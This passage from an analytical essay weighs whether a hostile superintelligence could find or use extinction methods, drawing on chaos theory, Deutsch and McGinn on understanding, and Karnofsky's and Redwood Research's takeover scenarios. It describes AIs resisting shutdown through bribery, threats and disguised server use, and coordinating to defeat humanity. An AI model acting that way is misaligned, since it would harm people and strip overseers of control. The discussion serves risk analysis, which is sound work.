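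The Observatory is right about the narrow question of scope. The three technologies are only a sample, and the team chose them because people already saw them as threats. But the sample is still evidence of how hard it is to cause extinction. Three specialists looked for ways to kill everyone with some of the most destructive technologies known, and they found one clear case, one they could not settle and one that fell short. A method nobody has thought of would have to be more lethal than at least some of these, and it would still have to kill people in the same isolated communities.

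### What physics rules out

The study's obstacles are mostly practical, so a clever enough agent might get around them, but no amount of cleverness removes physical limits. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, describes several physical limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Information cannot travel faster than light. Computation uses energy. Building things takes time and materials, and so do many experiments. Measurements have finite precision, which limits both prediction and control.

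These limits are real, but most of them are too loose to protect anyone. Light could circle the Earth about seven times in a second, so its speed would hardly affect a war on one planet, though it would hamper an empire that spanned the galaxy. The sunlight that falls on the Earth carries thousands of times as much power as civilisation uses, so an AI could expand a very long way before it ran out of energy. Another sceptic in *Why They Disagree* disputes this, arguing that the Earth lacks the energy and materials for a runaway AI. Genewein and colleagues concede that their limits do not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do some particular thing, such as cure ageing. It is also hard to predict whether one could cause extinction, which does not require omnipotence.

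The limits on time matter more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, analyses what happens when AI systems design better AI systems, and highlights the *generation time*, which is how long each new generation takes to produce. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months, so the model fits infinitely many generations into two years. If training and testing a new system always takes at least one month, progress may still be extremely fast, but there can be no more than one generation a month, so only finitely many fit into two years. Ord thinks something will probably stop the real process well before any infinity, but he also notes that it might level off many orders of magnitude above where it began, which would not be reassuring.

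### Fields where little is left to find

A more promising argument is that there may be few surprises left, even for a superintelligence, in a field where scientists know the governing laws and engineers have spent a century or two exploiting them.

Energy is the usual example. A superintelligence could not create energy, so it would have to collect it from sunlight, wind, fuel, the Earth's heat, the tides or atomic nuclei, just as humans do. Then it would have to move that energy to where it was useful. The laws of thermodynamics also limit how much better its machines could be. An engine that takes in heat at 1,500°C and gives it off at 27°C can turn at most

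1 − 300/1,773 ≈ 83 percent

of that heat into work (the temperatures in the formula are in kelvin). The best gas-fired power stations already get a little over 60 percent out of their fuel, so a perfect engine at these temperatures would beat them by only about a third. A superintelligence might well build working fusion plants or superconducting power lines where humans have struggled, but humans have thought of both.

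Chess provides some evidence that a much stronger mind may rediscover what weaker ones already know. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself chess without studying any human games. It became far stronger than any person, yet it came to favour openings that people had played for centuries. Go supports this idea less well, because Go programs contradicted more of what professionals believed about good play.

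The argument works for power stations, but extinction methods need not come from mature fields. Ecology and much of biology are far less settled than thermodynamics. A field can also seem mature when it isn't, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb discovered when its lithium reacted in a way they hadn't expected. And thermodynamics limits the efficiency of each machine, but not the number of machines. The solar panels in Yudkowsky and Soares's story are a familiar technology, built on a scale that nobody could survive.

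The maturity of physics makes wholly unfamiliar technology less likely in some fields. It is much weaker evidence against a superintelligence finding a new way to combine familiar technologies, which would count as a method humans had not thought of even if every part of it were already well known.

### Chaos

Chaos limits prediction in every field where it occurs. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, begins with a kind of story that people sometimes tell about superintelligence. An AI locked in a box says something that makes you use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person you meet. This starts a chain of events, too complicated for any human to follow, that ends with factories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts considers this ridiculous because some event in the chain will depend on something that no intelligence could have predicted.

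A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson explain in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that better thinking cannot eliminate these uncertainties, because every instrument has finite precision and quantum mechanics limits how precise even the best one can be. Ganguly (2025) formalizes this limit on prediction in *Dual Computational Horizons* and adds that an algorithmic agent cannot always verify how far ahead its predictions will hold.

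A simple case shows how severe this is. Let e be the error in a forecast at the start, T the time in which the error doubles, and L the error at which the forecast becomes useless. The forecast lasts for a time

t = T × log₂(L/e).

If T is five days for the weather, a figure that Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace to a 1966 study in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, a starting error of one-eighth of L doubles three times in 15 days, and the forecast becomes useless. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would allow about ten more doublings, so the forecast would last about 65 days. Another thousandfold improvement would extend it to about 115 days. A forecast that lasted a year would need a starting error roughly 10²² times smaller than L.

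The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this, because errors in its smallest and fastest motions grow quickest and then spread to the larger ones. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and because of it, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added five days and each later one added half as much as the last, all possible improvements together would never add more than ten days.

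*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra reasoning ability generally brings diminishing returns in the real world, because noisy data about chaotic processes can give only limited insight. AI Impacts gives the example of pinball, where neither a person nor a superintelligence can predict where the ball will come back once it has bounced more than a few times.

### How firm is the weather limit?

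Recent work with AI weather models suggests that the limit is less simple than the formula. Vonich and Hakim took one such model, GraphCast, and adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts from 2020 to fit the weather that followed. The average error at ten days fell by 86 percent, and in a subset adjusted over a longer period, some skill lasted to 33 days, more than twice the traditional limit of about two weeks. However, they could find the right starting conditions only because they already knew the outcome, and whether anyone could find them in advance is an open question. The same starting conditions helped much less in a different model, where the improvement peaked at 21 percent on day four, so some of the adjustments must have been making up for GraphCast's own faults.

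AI models now forecast the weather better than the best physics-based models on many common measures, yet they do not show the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, traced both facts to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. A model trained on such data learns how those motions usually affect the large-scale weather but does not reproduce the rapid errors they cause. The team ran four versions of a model called Pangu-Weather. The version that moved forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moved one hour at a time behaved more like the real atmosphere and gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days.

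People who rely on limits should find the history of weather forecasting a little worrying. One earlier estimate was that skilful forecasting from data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records, but the successful models use about 40. Chaos still limits these models, but the estimate went well beyond what chaos theory could guarantee. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly argues that more advanced AI is unlikely to break a true mathematical or physical limit, and more likely to find unexpected ways around the assumptions people had attached to it.

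Heninger and Johnson point out that it is often possible to predict a chaotic system's statistics even when nobody can say what the system will do. No one can forecast the weather in Chicago on a particular day next January, but everyone knows January will be colder than July. Some extinction methods would need only statistical predictions like this. The climate route that worried the RAND team, for example, depends on average temperatures over many years.

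### Steering without predicting

Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay objected that intelligent agents mostly succeed without predicting everything. People can't forecast next month's weather, so they build roofs and carry umbrellas. A good pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where her flippers can control it, rather than calculating 20 bounces ahead.

The formula for error growth shows why this works. An error that doubles every five days will be 64 times as large after a month if nobody corrects it. If an agent measures the system every five days and brings the error back to its original size, the error never more than doubles. The agent can continue for years with ordinary instruments, provided that it has some way of pushing the system back. In a chaotic system, a small push at the right moment can have a large effect.

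This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that chaos makes a superintelligence harmless. But it does not defend the story about the tone of voice, because the AI in that story acts once and never intervenes again. AI Impacts makes the same point about the weather. People can partly control it, for instance by seeding clouds, but they would have to adjust what they did every day as new uncertainties grew. One of the essay's readers suggested that if human minds are chaotic enough that an AI has to keep intervening, someone who went on a nature retreat might escape its influence.

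Chaos therefore makes an extinction method much less plausible if it depends on a single act starting a long chain of delicate effects. It matters little for a method that relies on average effects, or for an AI that monitors the results and corrects its plan as it goes. But such an AI needs sensors, power and working machines for as long as the plan lasts, and the people it is acting against can also monitor events and adjust their response.

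## The view that humans can understand anything an AI could discover

People can adjust to an AI's plan only if they can work out what the AI is doing. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are universal explainers, meaning that, given enough time, they can explain anything that has an explanation. On this view, an AI might find an extinction method first, but humans could eventually understand any method it found.

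### From universal computers to universal explainers

Deutsch starts from Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that one simple kind of machine can carry out every computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. Computer scientists call such a machine universal. An ordinary laptop is universal, apart from its limited memory, and so is a person who follows rules with a pencil and plenty of paper. In Naval's interview *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), Deutsch says that aliens from Alpha Centauri might have faster computers with more memory, but those computers could not compute anything that ours can't, unless quantum theory is wrong.

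Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for an AI that can really think. Together with the book, the essay gives an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. The human brain is a universal computer, so with enough time and memory it can carry out any computation that an AGI can.
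3. Technology can make up any human shortfall in speed or memory.
4. New explanations come from guessing and then criticising the guesses. Humans already do this about every subject, and an AGI would have to do the same.
5. Everything in nature has an explanation, and no explanation is open only to some higher kind of mind.
6. So no explanation is in principle beyond humans, and an AGI could be ahead of them only in speed and memory.

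The book defends the fifth premise against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The forum post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces Deutsch's reply. If human brains lack only speed or memory, he argues, computers can help them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something no machine could supply, then Rees is in effect claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

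Deutsch nevertheless writes that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". He also thinks that without running an AGI, nobody can prove what it will never think of. He therefore agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that people cannot list a superintelligence's ideas beforehand, and denies only that those ideas could be permanently beyond human understanding.

### Minds with blind spots

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that a mind's structure can put some truths permanently out of its reach. He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to an understanding of it. A monkey's mind, for example, is presumably closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn thinks of minds as biological products with different strengths and blind spots, so a monkey may be able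 to grasp things a rat cannot, and a human things a monkey cannot. He sees no reason to expect the human mind to have no blind spots.

His own example is consciousness. He believes that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but that humans cannot form the concept of that property. A mind can recognise a problem that it has no way to solve, as when a five-year-old puzzles over relativity theory. Unlike the child, however, the human species may never develop the abilities it lacks.

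McGinn's example exposes a weakness in Deutsch's reply to Rees. Electrons were natural before any creature on Earth could explain them. So something can have an explanation even if humans cannot explain it, and a person can believe that some truths are closed to humans without believing in anything supernatural.

Deutsch's better reply is that the animal comparison misleads. He thinks the ability to explain came all at once rather than by degrees, so an AGI could not stand as far above humans as humans stand above chimpanzees. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect, because what the ape lacks is a program. But an ape that could understand quantum theory after somebody rewired its brain cannot understand it today, so "can understand" may cover minds that would first need rewiring. If humans needed similar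 rewiring to follow a superintelligence, being able to understand it in principle would be little comfort. Deutsch holds that they wouldn't need it, since they already have the program.

It is hard to test whether McGinn is right, because an unsolved problem looks much the same whether it is beyond human understanding or merely difficult. He accepts that a long history of failure is not conclusive. He mentions that John Locke, in the seventeenth century, thought the true science of matter was forever beyond human minds, and that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

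Even if some truths are beyond human understanding, as the idea of cognitive closure holds, there may be no extinction methods among them. The problems McGinn considers closed to humans include consciousness, the self, meaning and free will, according to *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017). Extinction methods are physical processes, which are what humans have explained best.

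### Following the steps and finding them

The second premise of Deutsch's argument, that the brain is a universal computer, is probably the safest. However, it supports less than it seems to, because being able to carry out a computation doesn't mean being able to think of it.

Deutsch himself mentions the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 30 cities there are 29!/2 possible trips, or about 4.4 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe. A better program finds the shortest trip in seconds on the same computer, but somebody had to think of that program. Universality guarantees that humans could run any program an AI came up with, given enough time and paper, but not that they would have come up with it themselves.

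Deutsch can answer that the better program is just more knowledge, which humans can create by guessing and criticising. That may be so, but he says the search for understanding takes place in a space of ideas "far too large to be searched exhaustively". Humans could therefore be capable of having an idea and still never find it.

Running a program also differs from understanding it. One reader of the forum post pointed out that at kindergarten age he could have learned the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic without knowing why he was doing them. If he had forgotten the rules, he could not have worked them out again. Deutsch doesn't claim that computing is the same as understanding, which is why he needs the fourth premise. His argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that guessing and criticism can reach every explanation. That claim is a conjecture about minds, which the success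 of science supports but neither science's success nor Turing's mathematics proves.

Vlerick and Boudry draw a related distinction. People are *representationally* closed to something if they could never produce the true theory of it, and *psychologically* closed to a theory if they could never grasp it intuitively, even when shown it. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence, which is mostly about how baffled people feel, supports only psychological closure. If they are right, humans might one day hold a true theory of consciousness that nobody can grasp intuitively.

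People might be able to respond to an extinction method using a correct theory of it, even if they didn't understand the theory. It could still help them predict what the threat would do and choose countermeasures to test. Doctors used anaesthetics for generations before anyone could explain how they worked.

### Proofs that mathematicians have yet to understand

Mathematicians faced a real case of this kind in September 2026. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity, a point where they break down. According to De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, OpenAI released a manuscript and a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean proof makes the result certain, but De Toffoli and Duede did not think it was clear that the mathematical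 community had gained much understanding from it.

A proof can be logical, intelligible or both. A *logical* proof passes a mechanical check that requires no understanding of the argument, while an *intelligible* proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on and use to make further progress. The two used to come together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. An AI can now produce a logical proof without providing an intelligible one.

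Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that companies are producing solutions faster than mathematicians can absorb them. A new proof normally goes through many talks, discussions and simplifications before it reaches a textbook, and some ideas take decades or centuries to become tools that everyone uses. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) adds that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. He hopes that going through an AI's proof is easier than solving the problem from scratch, but says it can be exceptionally unpleasant and slow.

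This is good evidence that people can verify something without understanding it, but it is not evidence of cognitive closure. De Toffoli and Duede wrote four days after the announcement, too soon for anyone to be expected to have digested a proof of that size. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret such proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he compares them to the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof spread over thousands of pages and several decades, which no individual can fully absorb. Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, refused to sign the declaration. He writes in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that many mathematicians, including him, care more about solving problems than the declaration acknowledges.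 He and the signatories disagree about how much understanding matters, but both sides can accept that a proof may arrive without it.

People can be slow to understand a discovery even when the discoverer is human and wants to explain it. Cohn gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki, who in 2012 released a purported proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Other mathematicians still can't fully follow it. Cohn assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid; if it isn't, they may have struggled to follow it because it doesn't work.

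The mathematicians also had two advantages that people facing a hostile AI would lack. OpenAI gave them the proof, whereas an AI that wanted to kill everyone would have a strong reason to hide its method. They also had a program that could check the proof. No such program exists for plans in the physical world, so people who found the AI's plan might not be able to tell whether it would work.

### A century of work in a year

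Suppose human scientists, working without AI, would take 100 years to discover a certain way to cause human extinction. An AI discovers it in one year and needs two more to build what the method requires. In Deutsch's sense, humans can conceive of this method. But when the AI uses it in year 3, no human has conceived of it, and none would have for another 97 years.

Now suppose that somebody finds the AI's plans on the day it completes them, at the end of year 1. People have two years left. If U is the time they need to understand the method and R is the time they then need to prepare a defence, they are safe only if

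U + R ≤ 2 years.

Suppose humans have two years to understand a threat and build a defence that takes a year. If understanding takes six months, they finish with six months to spare. If it takes five years, they finish four years late, as the tenth-century householder with the drawings of an air conditioner would. If Deutsch is right, the time needed to understand is always finite, but his argument gives no reason to think that it is less than two years.

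Deutsch answers with the third premise. He tells Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to think just as fast. In the example, people with equally fast help, working on the same question from the start, would also find the method in year 1. If they got that help three years later, they would find it in year 4, a year too late. Patel doubts that anyone could expand human speed and memory so easily. At present people can't speed up their own thinking this way. They can ask a second AI to do the thinking, but then they must either take time to understand its answer or trust it without understanding it.

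Deutsch argues that early humans had the mental potential of modern people but made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. If he is right, people can take that long to understand something they were always capable of understanding. People in the Stone Age would have been able in principle to understand nuclear weapons, but that ability would not have protected them from one.

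If Deutsch is right, the stronger reading of "bounded by human intelligence", that some extinction methods are beyond anything humans are able to think of, is false. Even then, a superintelligence could find a method first and use it before anyone understood what was happening. The dispute with McGinn affects what people could gain from slowing AI down. If Deutsch is right, extra years always give humans a chance to catch up with a method, but no amount of time would help them understand one that was closed to human minds, as McGinn's view allows.

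## The view that known methods are already enough

Some writers think a capable, hostile AI could defeat humanity using the many methods of mass killing that humans have already described. If they are right, it matters less whether humans could understand a new extinction method. Most of their argument is about how the AI would gain power, and they treat the killing as the easier part.

### Winning by numbers

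Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a detailed case for this view in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He thinks AIs could defeat everyone even if they could do only what a human working remotely from a computer can do. He also summarises the usual argument, in which a superintelligence invents weapons nobody can match, but his own case does not rely on it.

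His numbers come from the gap between the cost of training an AI and the cost of running it. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing power that trained the AI could therefore run one copy for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and work out how to fit more copies onto it.

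The hardware to run this many agents is now on order. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, each using the best current models. Because agents also work nights and weekends, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) equates this to the working hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. But current agents can't do everything a remote worker can, and these counts depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* notes that dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives a figure about 500 times smaller than its own estimate. An error that large could reduce Karnofsky's 300 million copies to 600,000, which is closer to the size of a very large company than a country.

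In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses" with 50 million members, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who take ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. He thinks such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, though he rejects the idea that AI will inevitably choose to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei writes as if progress would mostly stop at that level. If progress continues beyond it, the argument that known methods are enough gets stronger, because a superintelligence could do anything Amodei's geniuses could.

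Karnofsky describes how AIs might resist being switched off using only known science. He agrees that humans could make things harder for the AIs by switching off their servers, but he thinks the AIs would look for somewhere safe from shutdown. They might bribe, threaten or bargain with people who could rent property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. From there they could expand until governments hesitated to attack them, as governments hesitate to attack many small countries.

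Others object that software has no body. Karnofsky answers that AIs could recruit people and operate machines remotely. The economics writer Noah Smith once argued that because language models could only talk, they could destroy humanity only by persuading people to do it or teaching them how. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* he defends that argument only for the models of early 2023.

Karnofsky's case has two gaps. First, he assumes that the AIs would coordinate against humans, and leaves the reasons for later essays. If they did, their being owned by many rival companies and governments wouldn't protect humans, but without that coordination, humans might have millions of capable AIs on their side, as Kraus suggested. Second, by "defeat" Karnofsky means that humans could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained, so an AI could defeat humanity in his sense without causing extinction.

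### Chimpanzees and pigeons

*Stuxnet, Not Skynet* takes its name from a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators false readings. It argues that humanity's defeat would be "downright boring". Humans have killed 80 percent of chimpanzees in about a century, through habitat destruction, poaching and disease. They did this without any remarkable weapon and mostly without trying, even though killing chimpanzees is illegal.

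According to the essay, people today rely for protection on institutions such as governments, armies and intelligence agencies. An AI that could outmanoeuvre these institutions would meet almost no resistance from individuals, and drones, robots, cyberweapons and engineered disease would be enough to kill them. The difficult part would be automating the economy first. Sceptics who demand an exact scenario are, according to the essay, putting "the human state on a pedestal".

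This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks governments are unbeatable. But chimpanzees are not extinct, and losing 80 percent of humans would leave 1.6 billion people. Wild chimpanzees also live only in parts of Africa and cannot work out what humans are doing to their forests.

The passenger pigeon is a better example for the essay's purpose. North America had billions of them in the early nineteenth century, and the last one died in 1914. Hunters used guns and nets, and learned by telegraph where the flocks were. Large numbers spread over half a continent did not save the species. But the pigeons kept nesting in enormous, easily found colonies even as hunters killed them, whereas hunted people would scatter and hide.

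### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, that an AI could take control first and kill everyone later, connects defeat to extinction. The Observatory points out that taking control by force requires far fewer deaths than extinction does. In 1940, after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, the Netherlands surrendered with a population of 9 million. The ratio is

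1,150 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013 percent,

or one death for every 7,800 inhabitants. At that rate, the whole world would surrender after about a million deaths.

If an AI took control first, part of the argument that people are too widely dispersed to wipe out would no longer apply. People survive disasters by moving, storing food, isolating themselves and learning from what goes wrong, and an AI that controlled them could prevent all of this. A weapon that would fail against a working civilisation might succeed against people who could no longer organise a defence. The AI could also spread its efforts to kill everyone over centuries.

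The Rotterdam ratio is much weaker evidence. It includes only deaths from one air raid, not those from the rest of the invasion. More importantly, the Dutch surrendered because they expected most of the population to live. Occupiers usually want their subjects alive to work, grow food and pay taxes. People who knew that surrender meant death would have no reason to surrender, whether 0.013 percent or 50 percent of them had already died. So an AI that intended to kill everyone would have to hide its intention or be strong enough not to need a surrender.

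The later history of the same occupation supports the Observatory's argument better than the surrender does. Control of the country gave the occupiers the use of population registers and railways, which helped them murder about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands. The invasion alone had not let them kill in this way. Tens of thousands of Jews still survived, many because other people hid them, and Allied armies eventually ended the occupation. If an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside army to end its control.

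Leaving aside routes to extinction that involve no takeover, the Observatory's argument comes to

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction, given takeover).

The Observatory is right that taking over is easier than killing everyone directly, which raises the first factor. But the second factor may be well below 1. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a guess of about 25 percent, counting any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. It also gives a guess that about half of the people alive would die on average. A reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50 percent than to 99 percent.

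### Extinction without a weapon

Most of Redwood Research's 25 percent estimate comes from a 15 percent chance that the AIs' industrial expansion kills everyone. The takeover itself accounts for about 5 percent, and an AI that actively wants people dead accounts for 4 percent.

Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains why industry might be so dangerous. It calls an AI *prepotent* if the AI would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of humans could stop the transformation, even if they all agreed to try. Such an AI need not be superintelligent. It might copy itself and use up resources too quickly for anyone to intervene, as a virus can destroy an organism much more intelligent than itself.

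Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and temperatures, air pressure and radiation within narrow limits. Machines can work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. If machines kept changing the planet to suit their own purposes, they might eventually push one of these conditions past what people can survive. Critch and Krueger accept that any particular pathway is unlikely, but think it much more likely that *some* pathway would be fatal. If there are n conditions and each has an independent probability p of failing, the probability that at least one fails is

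1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If there are ten conditions and each has a 10 percent chance of becoming unsurvivable, the chance that at least one does is about 65 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance, the total is under 10 percent, so the conclusion depends on a number nobody knows. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily chosen prepotent AI to an arbitrarily chosen planet, which would almost certainly be deadly. But nobody would choose an AI arbitrarily, since its builders would presumably want to live. Critch and Krueger accept that enough care might keep conditions survivable.

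The side-effect argument also makes it harder to separate known methods from unknown ones. People have already described industry making the Earth unliveable, but they may not have described the particular chemical process that would ruin the air or the water. Whether that method counts as one people have already thought of depends on how much detail a description needs. Someone who thinks known methods are enough can rely on the general description without specifying the process.

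Redwood Research thinks human extinction from AIs' industrial expansion is far from certain, because keeping people alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Even a very slight wish to spare humans could therefore be enough, and Redwood Research estimates a probability of about 85 percent that the AIs would have one. That wish might still not save humans if the AIs were impatient, were competing too fiercely to accept a delay, or never got around to acting on it.

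One reader who shared many of these intuitions put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If that estimate is right, most takeovers would probably end in extinction without any new method, whereas on Redwood Research's estimate most would not. The reader and Redwood Research disagree about what the AI would want, so identifying more weapons would not settle their disagreement.

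Critch also describes a slower route without a takeover, in which people gradually hand the economy to machines until industry no longer supports human life. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gives a 35 percent chance that humanity loses control of an early system and goes extinct, and another 50 percent for this gradual process. A reader objected that AI able to run such an economy would also bring technologies that could kill everyone much sooner. Critch agreed for extinctions completed within ten years, but said his slower process could last until 2050. His probabilities are personal judgements, and are much higher than Redwood Research's reasoning would suggest.

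### When a new method would still matter

Known methods are enough only if they still work when the AI tries them. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, ends by 2030 in either utopia or annihilation. Vitalik Buterin objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI in the scenario improves rapidly while everyone else's abilities stay about the same. Shib Magazine's *The Warning and the Fallout* lists some of the defences he proposes, including early detection of pathogens and stronger computer security. A reader of *Stuxnet, Not Skynet* similarly argued that if an AI needs robot factories, drones and laboratories to kill people, humans should keep control of them.

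If such defences worked, an AI would have to look for a route the defenders had missed. Total risk would fall, but methods nobody had described would matter more than they do now, because they would make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

Unknown methods also matter more to an AI with few resources. Karnofsky's AIs win because there are hundreds of millions of them. A single escaped copy on a few rented servers lacks that advantage. He thinks it could still hack its way onto more machines, make money and recruit allies until it had a large population, but this takes time and gives people chances to notice. A cheap method that nobody had thought of, like Nielsen's recipe for ruin, would let the AI skip these steps. It would offer the same shortcut to a murderous person with an AI and a small budget, who could never win a war against the world.

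Time matters in a less obvious way. Suppose people have a time T between noticing an attack and the point when nobody can stop it. As before, they need a time U to understand the method and a time R to prepare a defence. For a known method U is close to zero, so they can stop it if R ≤ T. They can stop a new one only if U + R ≤ T. Novelty therefore decides the outcome only when

R ≤ T < U + R.

If the defence takes one year and understanding a new method takes five, novelty matters when an attack leaves people at least one year but less than six. With only three months they would lose to a known method as well, and with ten years they could stop either. Preparing in advance for a known method widens this range. If people could deploy that defence in a month, they could stop a known method with a month's warning, but they would still need years to understand and stop a new one.

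After a takeover, an AI would already have the resources it needed, and humans could no longer block its methods or develop a defence in time. A new extinction method would therefore add very little. It would make the most difference before a takeover, while humans could still stop the AI from using known methods.

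## The view that an unnamed method cannot support a claim of risk

Before an AI takeover, companies and governments must decide how seriously to take a warning of extinction. Some critics give such a warning little weight unless the person making it can say how everyone would die. They argue only that a method nobody can name is not evidence of anything, and they can hold this view without believing that humans have already thought of every extinction method.

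People who hold this view argue first that a claim about an unnamed method cannot be tested. If somebody says that an AI will kill everyone with an engineered disease, specialists can ask how the disease would reach isolated communities, as the RAND team did. They have nothing to examine if the claim is only that the AI will use a method nobody has thought of. Even if researchers showed that ten methods would fail, a believer could say that the AI would use an eleventh. Since no result could count against the claim, it is hard to see how any result could support it.

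The same reasoning would also justify fear of almost anything. Suppose somebody wants to ban new varieties of wheat because one of them might cause human extinction through a mechanism unknown to science, and argues that the wheat is so dangerous because nobody knows the mechanism. Most people would reject the ban. Anyone who counts unknown ways of killing people should also count unknown ways of protecting them, since a friendly AI might find a defence that nobody has imagined.

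Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call catastrophe from an AI with the wrong aims a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and more measurements soon ruled out an impact. Unlike those astronomers, however, researchers trying to assess an unnamed method do not know what to measure.

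Critics also want something governments can act on. When a pathway is stated, people can try to block each step. Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes one in which the AI gets into biological laboratories and starts a plague. Kraus proposed safeguards against it and objected that a plague was unlikely to last for years without anyone suspecting an AI. He could not have done either if they had written only that the AI would think of something.

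### The argument of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the post had more than 150 million views within two days.

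Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means getting an AI to have the aims its makers intend. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees were generally more worried. Neither Hubinger nor Marks named a method in his post.

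Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* asked, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?", and the physicist Mano Singham titled a blog post *How could AI kill everyone?* (2026). ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story, includes Coxon's reply. He wrote that he needed to work on explaining this, and that "unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

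Journalists offered scenarios instead. Axios described people using AI to make weapons, and an AI that escapes human control, copies itself and attacks infrastructure. The Associated Press listed nuclear war, engineered disease and Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paper clip factories. Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026), a longer version of that story, adds Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage.

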